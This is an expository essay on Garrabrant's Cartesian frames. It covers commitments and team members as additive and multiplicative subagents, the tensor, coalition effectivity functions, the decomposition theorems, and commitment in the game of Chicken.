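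To keep every row in one of two frames, the commitment to S must be paired with the deletion of all rows that guarantee S. This deletion leaves the seaside road and the highway, as in the frame of the driver who has ruled out the country road. In terms of worlds, she promises to leave the environment some way of keeping the result out of S. A promise to keep the result out of S herself would be stricter and would also rule out the seaside road. A commitment to worlds can also remove every row. For example, no road guarantees a 7, so a driver who commits to the set {7} has no rows left.

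### Deleting columns instead of rows

*Assume* is the counterpart of Commit. It keeps all the rows and deletes columns. For a set F of columns, Assume(C, F) is the frame (A, F, ·). For a set S of worlds, Assume keeps only the columns whose entries all lie in S. Transposing a frame turns one operation into the other, so an assumption about the environment is formally a commitment by the environment.

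Deleting rows and deleting columns have opposite effects on the highest number that an agent can guarantee. Deleting rows can lower it but never raise it, while deleting columns can raise it but never lower it, provided that some column remains. The driver who has ruled out the country road can guarantee 5. If she may also assume e₃, she can guarantee 7 by taking the seaside road.

Garrabrant uses Assume to resolve an odd result about control. An agent controls whether the world lies in S if it can guarantee both S and its complement. By this definition, the person in the umbrella example controls nothing once the frame includes the meteor that strikes before she is born. Every row contains m, so every set she can guarantee contains m, and no two such sets can be complements. If we assume there is no meteor, the meteor's column disappears and she again controls whether she carries an umbrella.

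Neither the frame with the meteor nor the frame without it is a subagent of the other. As we saw earlier, there is no morphism from the smaller frame to the larger. In the other direction, no option in the smaller frame can produce m, so no morphism from the larger frame to the smaller can cover the meteor's column. So a better-informed agent is not a superagent of its less informed self. Garrabrant calls the relation that does hold *additive sub-environment*, which is the additive relation applied to the transposed frames.

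His example of a student combines the two operations. She can study for a test or ignore it. Until yesterday she could also have planned to copy someone's answers for a certain A+, but she decided against it. Her teacher is demanding, but she does not know this. There is a morphism from her present frame to yesterday's frame, which has an extra row, and another to the frame she would have if she knew about the teacher, which has fewer columns. By that test, both of these agents are at least as strong as she is now. There is no morphism in either direction between their two frames, so the strength she would gain from the extra option is not comparable here to the strength she would gain from the information.

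### Why deletion alone never raises expected value

If a commitment only deletes rows, it cannot make the agent better off by the usual standard of decision theory. The argument needs utilities and probabilities, which frames lack, so we have to add them. Let u(w) be the utility of world w and q(e) the probability of column e. The expected utility of option a is

U(a) = Σ q(e)·u(a·e),

where the sum runs over all columns. Let V(A) be the highest value of U among the options in a finite set A, and let B be a non-empty subset of A. Every option in B also belongs to A. Its entries and their probabilities are the same before and after the commitment, so its expected utility is the same too. The best option in B is therefore one that the agent could have chosen from A, and

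V(B) ≤ V(A).

The two are equal if and only if B still contains one of the best options in A. If the deletion makes two columns identical, we can merge them and add their probabilities without changing any expected utility.

If the entries in the driver's matrix are utilities and the three states are equally likely, the expected utility is 13/3 for the seaside road, 5 for the highway and 6 for the country road. Committing not to take the country road lowers her best attainable expected utility from 6 to 5. If instead e₂ has probability 0.2 and e₃ has probability 0.8, the seaside road has an expected utility of 6.6, and the commitment doesn't lower her best attainable expected utility. The commitment doesn't raise it for any probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Bob cooperates with probability q, Alice's expected utility is 2q if she cooperates and 1 + 2q if she defects, so a commitment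 to cooperate lowers her best attainable expected utility by 1, whatever q is.

The result also holds for any other rule that scores an option by that option's own entries, such as a rule that uses only the worst case, and not just for expected utility. It does require the columns and their probabilities to stay fixed. People do gain from making promises, but the gain has to come from something other than the deletion itself, such as changing how others behave once they know of the promise, or keeping the agent from later choosing an option by mistake. The additive relation includes neither effect, so it describes what a commitment does to an agent's options but not why anyone would make one.

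## Team members as parts of a joint choice

Unlike an agent that has made a commitment, a team member settles only one part of the team's move and leaves the rest to others, so the *externalizing definition* of a multiplicative subagent divides the team's choice in two. C is a multiplicative subagent of D, in symbols C ◁× D, if there are sets X, Y and Z and one function f from X × Y × Z to W such that

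C ≃ (X, Y × Z, f) and D ≃ (X × Y, Z, f).

X contains the member's part of the choice, Y the rest of the team's part, and Z the states of everything outside the team. The same x, y and z lead to the same world in both frames. The only difference is that Y belongs to the agent in D and to the environment in C.

Suppose that Alice and Bob can each press a button, which counts as pressed if either of them presses it. W contains just two worlds, "pressed" and "unpressed". X and Y each contain two options, press and refrain, and Z has a single element z, because nobody else matters. The function f gives "unpressed" if Alice and Bob both refrain and "pressed" otherwise. Alice's frame is (X, Y × Z):

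| | Bob presses | Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| press | pressed | pressed |
| refrain | pressed | unpressed |

Bob's frame is (Y, X × Z), the same matrix with the names exchanged:

| | Alice presses | Alice refrains |
|---|---|---|
| press | pressed | pressed |
| refrain | pressed | unpressed |

The team's frame is (X × Y, Z):

| | z |
|---|---|
| both press | pressed |
| only Alice presses | pressed |
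| only Bob presses | pressed |
| both refrain | unpressed |

Three of the team's rows are identical, so its frame is equivalent to a column of two worlds, and its agent chooses between them. Alice can guarantee "pressed" by pressing, but she cannot guarantee "unpressed".

C and D always contain the same worlds, since each matrix lists every value of f. A commitment can remove a world, as it removed the 6s when the driver ruled out the country road. If Bob is certain to press, Alice's frame shrinks to the single entry "pressed". She is still a subagent of the pair in the general sense, because the pair can pick any world that might come about, but she is not a multiplicative subagent, because her frame no longer contains "unpressed".

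### Reaching every option of the team

Under the currying definition, a subagent plays a game M whose outcomes are options of the larger agent. After a commitment, M has a single column. For C to be a multiplicative subagent of D, there must be an M in which every option of D's agent appears, with C ≃ D°(M). Alice's game is

| | Bob presses | Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| press | both press | only Alice presses |
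| refrain | only Bob presses | both refrain |

All four joint options appear. If Bob is certain to press, the right-hand column is missing, and Alice cannot bring about "only Alice presses" or "both refrain". Garrabrant and colleagues take the name "multiplicative" from this structure. The members act jointly, so each team action factors into one action for each member.

To get from M to the externalizing definition, let X be the set of rows of M, Y its columns and Z the columns of D. Let f(x, y, z) be the world that results when D's agent takes the option in row x and column y of M and D's environment is in state z. Then (X, Y × Z, f) is D°(M). The other frame, (X × Y, Z, f), has one row for each entry of M. Since every option of D's agent appears in M, these are the rows of D, possibly with repetitions. To get from the externalizing definition back to M, let M be the table of pairs (x,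 y), with extra columns if D has duplicate options that the pairs miss.

The condition can also be stated with morphisms. For C to be a subagent of D, the morphisms from C to D must together reach every column of C. For C to be a multiplicative subagent, they must also reach every row of D. In its reduced form, the team's frame has two rows, "pressed" and "unpressed", and there are two morphisms to it from Alice's frame. If Bob presses, both of her options go to "pressed". If he refrains, "press" goes to "pressed" and "refrain" goes to "unpressed". Together, the morphisms reach both of Alice's columns and both of the team's rows. The driver who has ruled out the country road fails this test because her own frame no longer contains a 6, so no morphism can reach the missing row of 6s.

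Transposing the frames turns the condition on rows into the condition on columns, so C ◁× D exactly when C ◁ D and D\* ◁ C\*. A player is part of the team, and the team's environment, which contains the opponents and the referee, is part of the player's environment, which also contains the team-mates. The externalizing definition has the same symmetry, since transposing both frames swaps X and Z and leaves Y in the middle.

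Alice can choose between cake and pie or leave the choice to Bob. She and the pair they form are subagents of each other, which now looks less odd because she is a multiplicative subagent of the pair, while the pair is an additive subagent of her.

### Moving a choice across the boundary

Garrabrant's operation *External* constructs multiplicative subagents by moving part of an agent's choice into its environment. Let B be a partition of the option set A, that is, a division of A into non-empty parts that do not overlap. One can choose an option in two steps, by choosing a part and by settling which option to take from each part. Let A/B be the set of all functions q that select one option, q(b), from each part b. There are two ways to divide the work:

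External(C, B) = (A/B, B × E) and External(C, mod B) = (B, A/B × E).

In both frames the entry for q, b and e is q(b)·e. In the first, the agent makes the selections and the environment chooses the part, and in the second these roles are swapped. Both frames are multiplicative subagents of C, because they meet the externalizing definition with f(q, b, e) = q(b)·e.

In his *Alignment Newsletter* summary of Garrabrant's series, Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, illustrates this with a single person. Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. If we externalise the first decision, the remaining agent is the part of Alice that must carry out whichever plan it receives. A single mind that makes decisions at several levels can therefore have multiplicative subagents too.

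Applied to the button, External recovers the two members from the team. Put the team's four options into two parts according to what Alice does. A function q that selects one option from each part is then a rule for Bob, and External(D, B), with D as the team's frame, is

| | Alice presses | Alice refrains |
|---|---|---|
| always press | pressed | pressed |
| do the opposite of Alice | pressed | pressed |
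| copy Alice | pressed | unpressed |
| never press | pressed | unpressed |

Deleting duplicates gives Bob's frame. External(D, mod B), whose agent decides only whether Alice presses, reduces to Alice's frame in the same way.

This works only because the worlds don't record who pressed. If they did, all four rows would differ, and the agent would be a Bob who sees Alice's move before making his own. Garrabrant and colleagues explain the construction with a team of two. They represent Player 1 by a partition because Player 1 can only narrow the team's behaviour to a set of possibilities, and Player 2 by a function because Player 2 settles what happens within whichever set remains. That description fits players who move in turn better than players who move simultaneously.

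*Internal* moves part of the environment's choice into the agent. For a partition F of the environment's options E,

Internal(C, F) = (F × A, E/F) and Internal(C, mod F) = (E/F × A, F),

where the entry for a part p, an option a and a selection q is a·q(p). C is a multiplicative subagent of both. In Alice's frame, let each column be a part by itself. Only one selection q is then possible, so Internal(C, F) has a single column, and its four rows combine what Alice does with what Bob does. This is the team's frame.

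Garrabrant also defines both operations using a property of the world, such as the weather, instead of a partition of options. Two of the agent's options then belong to the same part if they give the property the same value in every column. Two of the environment's options belong to the same part if they do so in every row. "Externalise the weather" can then be applied to any frame over the same worlds.

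External and Internal are not inverses. Shah points out that if the environment already determines the weather, externalising the weather leaves the frame unchanged, but internalising it afterwards puts the rain under the agent's control. The opposite order can also fail to restore the original frame. Internalising the weather in the two-by-two umbrella frame lets the agent pick any of the four worlds. Externalising the weather again returns it to the environment, but the agent now chooses an umbrella option for each kind of weather, which gives the four-row frame of the person who looks out of the window. Internalising and then externalising the weather in that four-row frame leaves it unchanged. Shah reports the general result that an agent can observe a property exactly when internalising and then externalising it gives back the original frame.

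He also applies External to time. If we externalise the moves a chess player has already made, her present self becomes one member of a team that plays the whole game.

### Sisters, and a team with one player missing

If C is (X, Y × Z, f) and D is (X × Y, Z, f), then (Y, X × Z, f) is a *sister* of C in D. Bob is Alice's sister in the pair, and the two frames that External produces from one partition are also sisters. One sister of a football player is the rest of the team, taken as a single agent. Brothers, by contrast, result from different commitments by one agent.

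One can calculate a sister from the frame C of a member and the frame D of a team. Its options are the morphisms from C to D, and its environment's options are all pairs (a, z), where a is an option of C's agent and z is a state of D's environment. The entry for a morphism (g, h) and a pair (a, z) is the world that results when D's agent takes the option g(a) in state z. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the seventh post of Garrabrant's series, writes this frame as C ⊸ D (the symbol is pronounced "lollipop") and describes it as D with a C-shaped hole in it. The post compares it to a football team without one of its players. The incomplete team's environment consists of the missing player and everything that the whole team would face.

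The two morphisms from Alice's frame to the team's reduced frame give C ⊸ D two rows. One contains "pressed" whatever Alice does, and the other contains "pressed" if she presses and "unpressed" if she refrains. These rows are Bob's two options, so removing Alice from the team leaves Bob. However, combining Alice and Bob does not always give back the team.

### The tensor and the unseen third presser

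Garrabrant defines the *tensor*, C ⊗ D, which combines two agents into a team. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* compares it to the sum using a mining robot and a drilling robot whose decisions an AI supervisor can override. In the sum, the supervisor chooses one robot to control and the other runs on its own, while in the tensor it controls both at once.

Let C = (A, E, ·) be Alice's frame and D = (B, F, ⋆) be Bob's. The rows of C ⊗ D are all pairs (a, b). The columns take more thought, because Bob is part of Alice's environment and Alice is part of his. Each column has to determine a complete state of Alice's environment once Bob has chosen, and a complete state of Bob's environment once Alice has chosen. It therefore consists of a function h from B to E and a function g from A to F. The two must lead to the same world, so for every a and b,

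a·h(b) = b⋆g(a).

This is the equation for a morphism from C to D\*. The columns of C ⊗ D are all the morphisms from C to D\*, and the entry in row (a, b) is the world that both sides of the equation equal.

For the button there are four candidates for h and four for g. Consider first the case in which Alice refrains and Bob presses. The button counts as pressed in Bob's frame, so h(press) must be the column of Alice's frame in which the button is pressed even though she refrains. By the same argument, g(press) must be the corresponding column of Bob's frame. If both refrain, the two frames must still agree, so h(refrain) and g(refrain) are either both the column that leaves the button unpressed or both the column in which it is pressed anyway. Two of the sixteen pairs of functions therefore qualify:

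| | nobody else presses | someone else presses |
|---|---|---|
| both press | pressed | pressed |
| only Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| only Bob presses | pressed | pressed |
| both refrain | unpressed | pressed |

The left column is the team's frame. In the right column, the button is pressed although Alice and Bob both refrain, so a third person must have pressed it. Alice's frame allows for this because the entries in the column labeled "Bob presses" are the results of a press by anyone other than Alice, whether or not that person is Bob.

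Deleting the duplicate rows leaves two rows and two columns. This is Alice's own frame, except for the order of the columns. So under the tensor, Alice gains no power by joining with Bob, because a third person might still press the button whatever the two of them do.

Shah describes the same problem with a player he calls Charlie. Alice's and Bob's frames do not determine the frame of the two-person team, because each is compatible with a Charlie who might also press. Shah attributes the difficulty to describing the world too coarsely. If the worlds record who pressed, every world in the "press" row of Alice's frame includes a press by her, and no world in the "refrain" row does. The same holds for Bob in his frame. When Alice presses and Bob refrains, the only world that fits both frames is the one in which she alone pressed. Each of the other three combinations also fits only one world,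 so the tensor has a single column and is exactly the team's frame.

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* has an example with more surplus columns. Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party, and the majority decides. If the worlds record who voted for the party, only two of 256 pairs of functions are morphisms, and the tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames has one column for each way Luke can vote. If the worlds record only whether there is a party, it has six:

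| votes for the party | never | both needed | Jack decides | Kate decides | one is enough | always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack and Kate | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| only Jack | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| only Kate | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| neither | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Under majority rule, the party needs both Jack's and Kate's votes if Luke votes against it, and only one of them if he votes for it. The other four columns don't fit this rule, but they fit one in which a coin toss decides whether the majority rules or a randomly chosen voter becomes dictator. Over these coarse worlds, Jack's and Kate's frames are each the same under both rules, so no operation on the two frames alone could give the right team in both cases.

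### Deleting the surplus columns

The remedy resembles the sub-sum. A *sub-tensor* of C and D keeps all the rows of C ⊗ D but only some set T of its columns, provided that

C ≃ (A, B × T) and D ≃ (B, A × T).

Moving Bob's choice back into the environment must give Alice's frame, and moving Alice's choice back must give Bob's. The button's tensor has two columns, so T can be any of four sets. If T contains only the column "nobody else presses", both conditions hold, and the sub-tensor is the team's frame. They also hold if T contains both columns, because the extra column only adds duplicate columns to each member's frame. They fail if T contains only "someone else presses" or is empty, because "unpressed" then never appears.

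There are therefore two sub-tensors, one without Charlie and one with him, and the modeller has to know which one applies. The conditions only prevent her from deleting too much. In the vote, for example, she may keep only the two columns that fit majority rule, but she may not keep only the column in which Jack decides, because Kate's vote would then never matter, and in Kate's own frame it sometimes does.

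The two conditions are the externalizing definition with X = A, Y = B and Z = T, so C is a multiplicative subagent of any sub-tensor of C and D. Conversely, if a function f meets the externalizing definition, each z in Z gives a morphism from the member's frame to the transpose of the sister's frame, with g(x) = (x, z) and h(y) = (y, z), because both sides of the equation then equal f(x, y, z). The sub-tensor keeps these morphisms as its columns. C is therefore a multiplicative subagent of a frame exactly when that frame is equivalent to a sub-tensor of C and some sister.

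### What a coalition can force

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish their approach from social choice theory, where results such as Arrow's theorem concern ways to combine the members' rankings of a fixed set of alternatives. Frames concern actions, and a group can have options that no member has. But social choice theorists have also studied what groups can do. In the early 1980s Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced *effectivity functions*, which list the sets of outcomes that each coalition of players can force. A coalition K can force a set S if its members have a combination of moves that puts the outcome in S whatever everyone else does. The agent of a single frame can force S exactly when it has a row whose entries all lie in S.

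Alice alone can force "pressed" but not "unpressed", and so can Bob. The pair can force either. If Charlie can also press, the pair loses the power to force "unpressed":

| Coalition | Without Charlie | With Charlie |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | pressed | pressed |
| Bob | pressed | pressed |
| Alice and Bob | pressed, unpressed | pressed |
| Alice, Bob and Charlie | | pressed, unpressed |

The main law of effectivity functions is *superadditivity*. If K and L have no members in common, and K can force S and L can force T, then K and L together can force S ∩ T, the outcomes that lie in both sets. The externalizing definition implies this law. Suppose option x guarantees S in Alice's frame and option y guarantees T in Bob's. Every entry f(x, y, z) in row (x, y) of the team's frame also appears in row x of Alice's frame and in row y of Bob's, so it lies in both S and T.

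Two separate agents therefore cannot have the power to force incompatible outcomes. Garrabrant finds the same limit for the tensor. If one agent can guarantee S and another can guarantee its complement, no morphism can satisfy the equation for both, so their tensor has rows but no columns. The same happens when an agent that controls anything is combined with itself, because the "team" could then make the same agent do two contradictory things.

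Superadditivity gives only a lower limit on a coalition's power. Alice can force "pressed", so the pair can too, but neither member can force anything that would give the pair "unpressed". That power follows from another condition, which Marc Pauly used in the early 2000s when he developed *coalition logic*. In this logic the formula [K]φ means that K can force an outcome in which φ is true. Pauly worked out which effectivity functions can arise from a game in which all players move at once. With finitely many outcomes, five conditions are enough:

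- No coalition can force the empty set.
- Every coalition can force the set of all outcomes.
- A coalition that can force a set can force any larger set.
- Superadditivity holds.
- All the players together can force S unless the outcome is bound to fall outside S whatever anyone does.

Under the last condition, Alice and Bob can together force "unpressed" if they are the only players, but not if Charlie is also playing. Their individual powers are the same in both games, so those powers do not determine what the pair can force, and neither do their frames. Coalition logic avoids this problem by starting from a complete list of players. A frame has no such list, so the choice of a sub-tensor has to supply the missing information.

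An effectivity function keeps what each group can guarantee and, like a frame, contains nothing about whether the members want the same thing. It loses the way an agent's choice matters when she can guarantee nothing. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a switch for the same lamp, and that flipping either switch always changes whether the lamp is on:

| | Bob's switch up | Bob's switch down |
|---|---|---|
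| Alice's switch up | on | off |
| Alice's switch down | off | on |

Alice can force neither "on" nor "off", so she has the same entry in the effectivity function as a bystander who has no switch. Yet whatever Bob does, her choice decides whether the lamp is on. The frames preserve this difference. The bystander, whose frame is the single row "on, off", is a subagent of Alice, but Alice is not a subagent of the bystander. The required morphism would need a column of Alice's frame in which both of her options lead to the same world, and her frame has no such column.

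## How the two kinds combine, and what the common definition leaves out

A small agent can be related to a large one through both commitment and membership. In one of Garrabrant's examples, a group of children decides whether to play baseball or football against another group. When the group chooses football, it gives up all its plans for baseball, so the football team is an additive subagent of the original group. Alice, a member of the team, chooses only her own part of what the team does, which makes her a multiplicative subagent of the football team. Alice as a baseball player would have had different options and a different environment, so she needs a separate frame.

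Alice the footballer is a subagent of the original group, but she is not a multiplicative subagent, because her frame contains no world with a baseball game. She is also not an additive subagent, because her environment contains team-mates and the group's does not.

### Every subagent in two steps

The *first decomposition theorem* extends this pattern to all subagents:

C₀ ◁ C₁ if and only if there is a frame C₂ with C₀ ◁× C₂ ◁₊ C₁.

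If C₀ ◁× C₂ and C₂ ◁₊ C₁, then C₀ ◁ C₁, because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents and the relation is transitive. For the converse, Garrabrant and colleagues start from the currying definition. If C₀ ◁ C₁, there is a game M whose outcomes are options of C₁'s agent, with C₀ ≃ C₁°(M). Deleting from C₁ every row that never appears as an outcome of M gives a frame C₂. Deleting rows is a commitment, so C₂ ◁₊ C₁. The remaining rows lead to the same worlds, so C₂°(M) is the same frame as C₁°(M), and C₀ ≃ C₂°(M). Every option of C₂'s agent appears as an outcome of M, which is the condition for C₀ ◁× C₂.

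Suppose there are only two children, who each attack or defend in football and pitch or catch in baseball. The group has eight options, four in each sport. Only the football options appear in Alice the footballer's game, so the proof step is to delete the four baseball rows, which leaves the football team.

The intermediate agent is sometimes harder to recognise. In the example of Alice and Bob's button, if Bob is certain to press, Alice's game has two outcomes, "both press" and "only Bob presses", and C₂ is the pair after it has ruled out the other two joint options. The construction represents Bob's predictability as a commitment by the pair, although neither of them has promised anything. Garrabrant acknowledges that the factoring feels less natural in some cases than it does for the children.

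The commitment can also come second. For each option b of C₁'s agent, we can add a row to M that yields b in every column. If M has at least one column, every option now appears, so the enlarged game gives a multiplicative subagent of C₁. Deleting the added rows is a commitment that leads back to C₀. Any subagent with at least one column is therefore also an additive subagent of some multiplicative subagent. In the example, the frames fit just as well if Alice starts as a captain who can either dictate the group's whole plan, baseball included, or just play her part in a football match, and then promises not to dictate.

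### What a morphism is made of

The *second decomposition theorem* concerns morphisms and uses the mirror image of the subagent relation. C is a *sub-environment* of D, written C ◁\* D, if D\* ◁ C\*, that is, if D's environment is a subagent of C's environment once we transpose both frames. In the additive version, C ◁\*₊ D, we get D from C by deleting columns, as when we assume there will be no meteor. The theorem states that there is a morphism from C₀ to C₁ if and only if there is a frame C₂ with

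C₀ ◁\*₊ C₂ ◁₊ C₁.

Given a morphism (g, h) from C₀ = (A, E, ·) to C₁ = (B, F, ⋆), let C₂ have rows indexed by A and columns indexed by F, with the entry g(a)⋆f = a·h(f) in row a and column f. C₂ combines the agent of C₀ with the environment of C₁. Its rows are rows of C₁, so C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁. Its columns are columns of C₀, so C₀ is an additive sub-environment of C₂. Conversely, if some C₂ satisfies both relations, they give morphisms from C₀ to C₂ and from C₂ to C₁, which compose to a morphism from C₀ to C₁.

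For example, there is a morphism from the two-row umbrella frame with the meteor to the four-row frame of the person who looks out of the window and faces no meteor. It passes through the plain two-by-two frame. The first step removes the meteor, and the second adds the two options that depend on the weather. Whenever a morphism shows that one agent is at least as strong as another, the first differs from the second only by having fewer environments, more options or both.

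A multiplicative subagent C of D, such as a team member, is both a subagent and a sub-environment of D. In categorical terms, every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, and every morphism from 1 to D factors through C. Here 1 is the transpose of ⊥ and has a single row containing every world. The morphisms from 1 to D correspond to the rows of D. Commitments lack this symmetry, because transposing a commitment gives an assumption about the environment.

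### The standard notion of a part

A commenter on Garrabrant's series raised a stricter notion of a part, the subobject, which also covers commitment. The entry *subobject* in nLab, an online reference work on category theory, defines a subobject of D as a class of interchangeable *monomorphisms* into D. A morphism φ is a monomorphism if composing it after two different morphisms always gives different results, so φ∘α = φ∘β implies α = β.

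For frames, this means that, for φ = (g, h), g sends different options to different options and h reaches every column of C. If g sent two options to the same one, the two morphisms from 1 to C that pick out those options would become equal when composed with φ. If h missed a column e, we could find two such morphisms from a frame with two columns and no options. The equation for morphisms holds automatically when there are no options, so a morphism from this frame to C can send C's columns to the two columns in any way. Two morphisms that differ only at e therefore become equal when composed with φ.

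For frames without duplicates, the subobjects of D are exactly the agents D can become by making a commitment. If φ from C to D is a monomorphism, the options of C correspond to some of D's rows, and restricting D's columns to those rows gives exactly the columns of C, perhaps with repeats, so C is D after a commitment. Conversely, a commitment gives a single morphism whose h reaches every column of C. Its g can't merge two options, because they would then have the same entry in every column and C would contain a duplicate, so the morphism is a monomorphism.

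Adopting subobjects would therefore exclude every team member whose frame the team could not also have reached by a commitment. With finitely many columns, that includes every member who faces more distinct columns than her team does. Consider again the forward whose team-mate may run left or right while the opponents press or hold back. The team's frame has two columns and the forward's has four. In the morphism for a team-mate who runs left, g sends "left" to LL and "right" to RL, and h sends "press" to "left, press" and "hold" to "left, hold". It misses both columns in which the team-mate runs right. The only other morphism misses the two in which he runs left, so neither is a monomorphism. The nearest subobject is a forward whose team-mate is bound to run left:

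| | press | hold |
|---|---|---|
| left | LL, press | LL, hold |
| right | RL, press | RL, hold |

This is the frame of a team that has ruled out LR and RR. A forward who does not know what her team-mate will do is not a subobject of her team, although a theory of teams needs to cover this ordinary case.

A few members do survive. In the example of the lamp that changes whenever Alice or Bob flips a switch, Alice could form a team with a bystander who has no switch. The team's frame is Alice's own, and the bystander, whose frame is the row "on, off", is a multiplicative subagent of it. Alice could also arrive at that row by promising to leave her switch up. The two frames therefore stand in both relations, and we can't tell from the frames whether Alice made a promise or a second person had no switch.

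*quotient agents ii* (2025) also begins from the likeness between subagents and subobjects, and asks what the reverse notion, a "quotient agent", might be. It likens a subagent to a member of a team, an emotional drive within a person or a participant in an economy. These are all parts of a whole, but in the theory of frames subobjects capture promises and leave out most members of a whole. The theory also gives the reverse notion a definite meaning. Transposing turns subobjects into quotients, so a quotient of D is D with some of its columns deleted, an agent that can rule out some states of its environment. Up to duplicates, the second decomposition theorem splits any morphism into a quotient followed by a subobject. The commenter had suggested that monomorphisms would appear in such factorisations.

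In *Category-theory-first approaches*, a comment on the last post of his series, Garrabrant writes that someone more proficient in category theory could rebuild the framework from the ground up and make it much better.

### One concept or two

Garrabrant claims that the two relations are primarily one concept, partly because the categorical definition is simple. The first decomposition theorem also shows that every instance of the definition is some combination of a commitment and a membership.

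The general definition is simpler than either of its special versions. But the definition of a subobject is at least as simple, uses standard vocabulary and distinguishes promises from most teams. Simplicity is therefore a reason to prefer the general definition to the narrower one only if we already want to group teams and promises together.

Factoring is weaker evidence than it seems that additive and multiplicative subagents are one concept. We can chain any two relations to get a third that covers both, and Garrabrant describes the subagent relation as the result of chaining the additive and multiplicative ones. It is surprising that two steps always suffice, but this doesn't make the steps alike. Morphisms also factor into two steps, and by the same reasoning, removing environments (such as by learning that there will be no meteor) and adding options (such as by acquiring a new road)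 would be one concept.

The currying definition is a better reason to treat the two kinds as one relation. In both, the smaller agent plays a game whose outcome is the larger agent's move. A commitment requires this game to have a single column, and a membership requires its outcomes to cover all of the larger agent's moves. Both restrictions can hold at once, as they do for the bystander at the lamp. The consequences of the shared structure include transitivity and the rule that a superagent can guarantee whatever its subagent can.

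Garrabrant's account of time, in the last post of the series, shows that the distinction between additive and multiplicative subagents does not match the one between later selves and parts that exist side by side. In his example, Yosef and Zoe build a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. At first Yosef has eight options, because he picks a first digit and one of four rules for how the third digit depends on the second. Externalising the first digit gives a later Yosef with sixteen options, because he picks a third digit for each of the four possible combinations of the first two. He can no longer guarantee that the first digit is 0, but he can now observe the second digit, which the earlier Yosef could use only for his last choice.

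The later Yosef is a multiplicative subagent of the earlier one. Garrabrant represents successive moments as finer and finer partitions of the possible histories, and the agents that start at those moments form a chain of multiplicative subagents. Along the chain, what the agent controls can only shrink and what it can observe can only grow. He mentions an additive alternative, in which the passage of time eliminates possible worlds instead of distinguishing them, but finds the multiplicative view better motivated. Making a promise therefore produces a different kind of subagent of the earlier self than living another day does.

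All this fits two concepts with a shared core better than it fits one. Someone who knows only that C ◁ D can infer what D can guarantee, but not the two facts that distinguish a player from a promiser: whether C can still bring about every world that D can, and whether the relation still holds after transposition.

### Probability, utility and later work

The first open problem listed in the 2021 paper is adding a probability measure over environments. Doing so would make the two kinds differ more. A commitment leaves the columns unchanged, so the old probabilities still apply. A team member's columns also include what her team-mates do, which the team's probabilities don't cover. For example, the team of Alice and Bob has a single column, with probability 1. To choose well, Alice alone needs a probability that Bob will press, which the team's frame doesn't contain. One would have to attach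 probabilities to the columns of the game M, and joint probabilities if the team-mates respond to events outside the team. For a commitment, M has only one column, so no extra probabilities are needed.

Garrabrant and colleagues expect utility to be easier to add, and the 2s and 3s in their snack example are a start. But a single function from worlds to numbers gives every member the same interests. They want to ask whether the members' values agree with the group's, how much misalignment a group can tolerate and still act successfully, and which members are most important to keep aligned. These questions require a separate utility function for each member, which is where preference-based accounts start. They also have in mind the *independence thesis* in philosophy, which holds that rational agents may form an irrational group and irrational agents a rational one. Frames let the group be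 an agent with options, so once the theory has probabilities and utilities, one standard, such as maximising expected utility, could apply to both the members and the group.

The paper's other questions are more mathematical. Can one generate a set of subagents with useful closure properties from a given frame, and what structure would that set have? Could category theory serve as an independent foundation, and would the links with linear logic help? In comments under the last post, Garrabrant adds a problem he calls major. A frame presupposes a complete set of possible worlds, including those that never come about, which is hard to reconcile with *logical uncertainty*, the uncertainty of a reasoner who has not yet worked out what follows from what it knows. He also asks whether deciding if a morphism exists between two frames is NP-complete, meaning among the hardest problems whose solutions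 are quick to check.

Little published work appears to have taken up any of this by 2026. Garrabrant had moved on to a new framework, which deals with time and causality, before the frames paper came out. He discussed it in June 2021 on the AXRP podcast, in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), where the interviewer introduced it as a way to model dependencies without taking belief or agency as primitive. When Garrabrant (2021) announced the frames paper that September, he also announced a paper on factored sets. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) does build on frames. It uses them as its model of an optimiser because they keep agent and environment formally separate while leaving the agent inside the world. However, it applies only the basic definitions, and the algebra of subagents has developed little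 since the 2021 paper.

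## Why an agent would bind its later self

A commitment that only deletes options cannot raise an agent's best expected utility, so the additive relation does not explain why anyone would make one. Economists studied this question in the 1950s. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) examines commitments that change what other people do, and Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) examines those that keep a person from abandoning her own plans.

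### Throwing away the steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's:

| | second swerves | second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| first swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| first goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the second driver swerves with probability q, the first driver expects a payoff of 1 + 2q from swerving and 4q from going straight. These are equal when q = 1/2, so the game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time and expects a payoff of 2.

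Now suppose the first driver throws her steering wheel out of the window and the second driver sees her do it. She can only go straight, so he gets 1 if he swerves and 0 if he doesn't. He swerves, and she gets 4.

Her gain from 2 to 4 comes entirely from the change in what he does. If she gets rid of the wheel in secret, he still swerves half the time and she still expects 2. If he swerves only a quarter of the time, the secret commitment leaves her worse off, because she expects 1 from going straight and would have expected 1.5 from swerving.

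To represent this, we have to add an earlier move that the second driver can see. The first driver throws away the wheel or keeps it, and his behaviour becomes a policy with one response for each case. Her payoffs are:

| | always swerves | swerves only if the wheel is gone | swerves only if she keeps the wheel | never swerves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| throw away the wheel | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| keep it and swerve | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
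| keep it and go straight | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If he always swerves when the wheel is gone and swerves half the time otherwise, the first two columns have probability 1/2 each, and the three rows have expected payoffs of 4, 2 and 2. Throwing away the wheel is her best option in this larger frame, so her gain from doing it is consistent with the result that deleting rows never helps.

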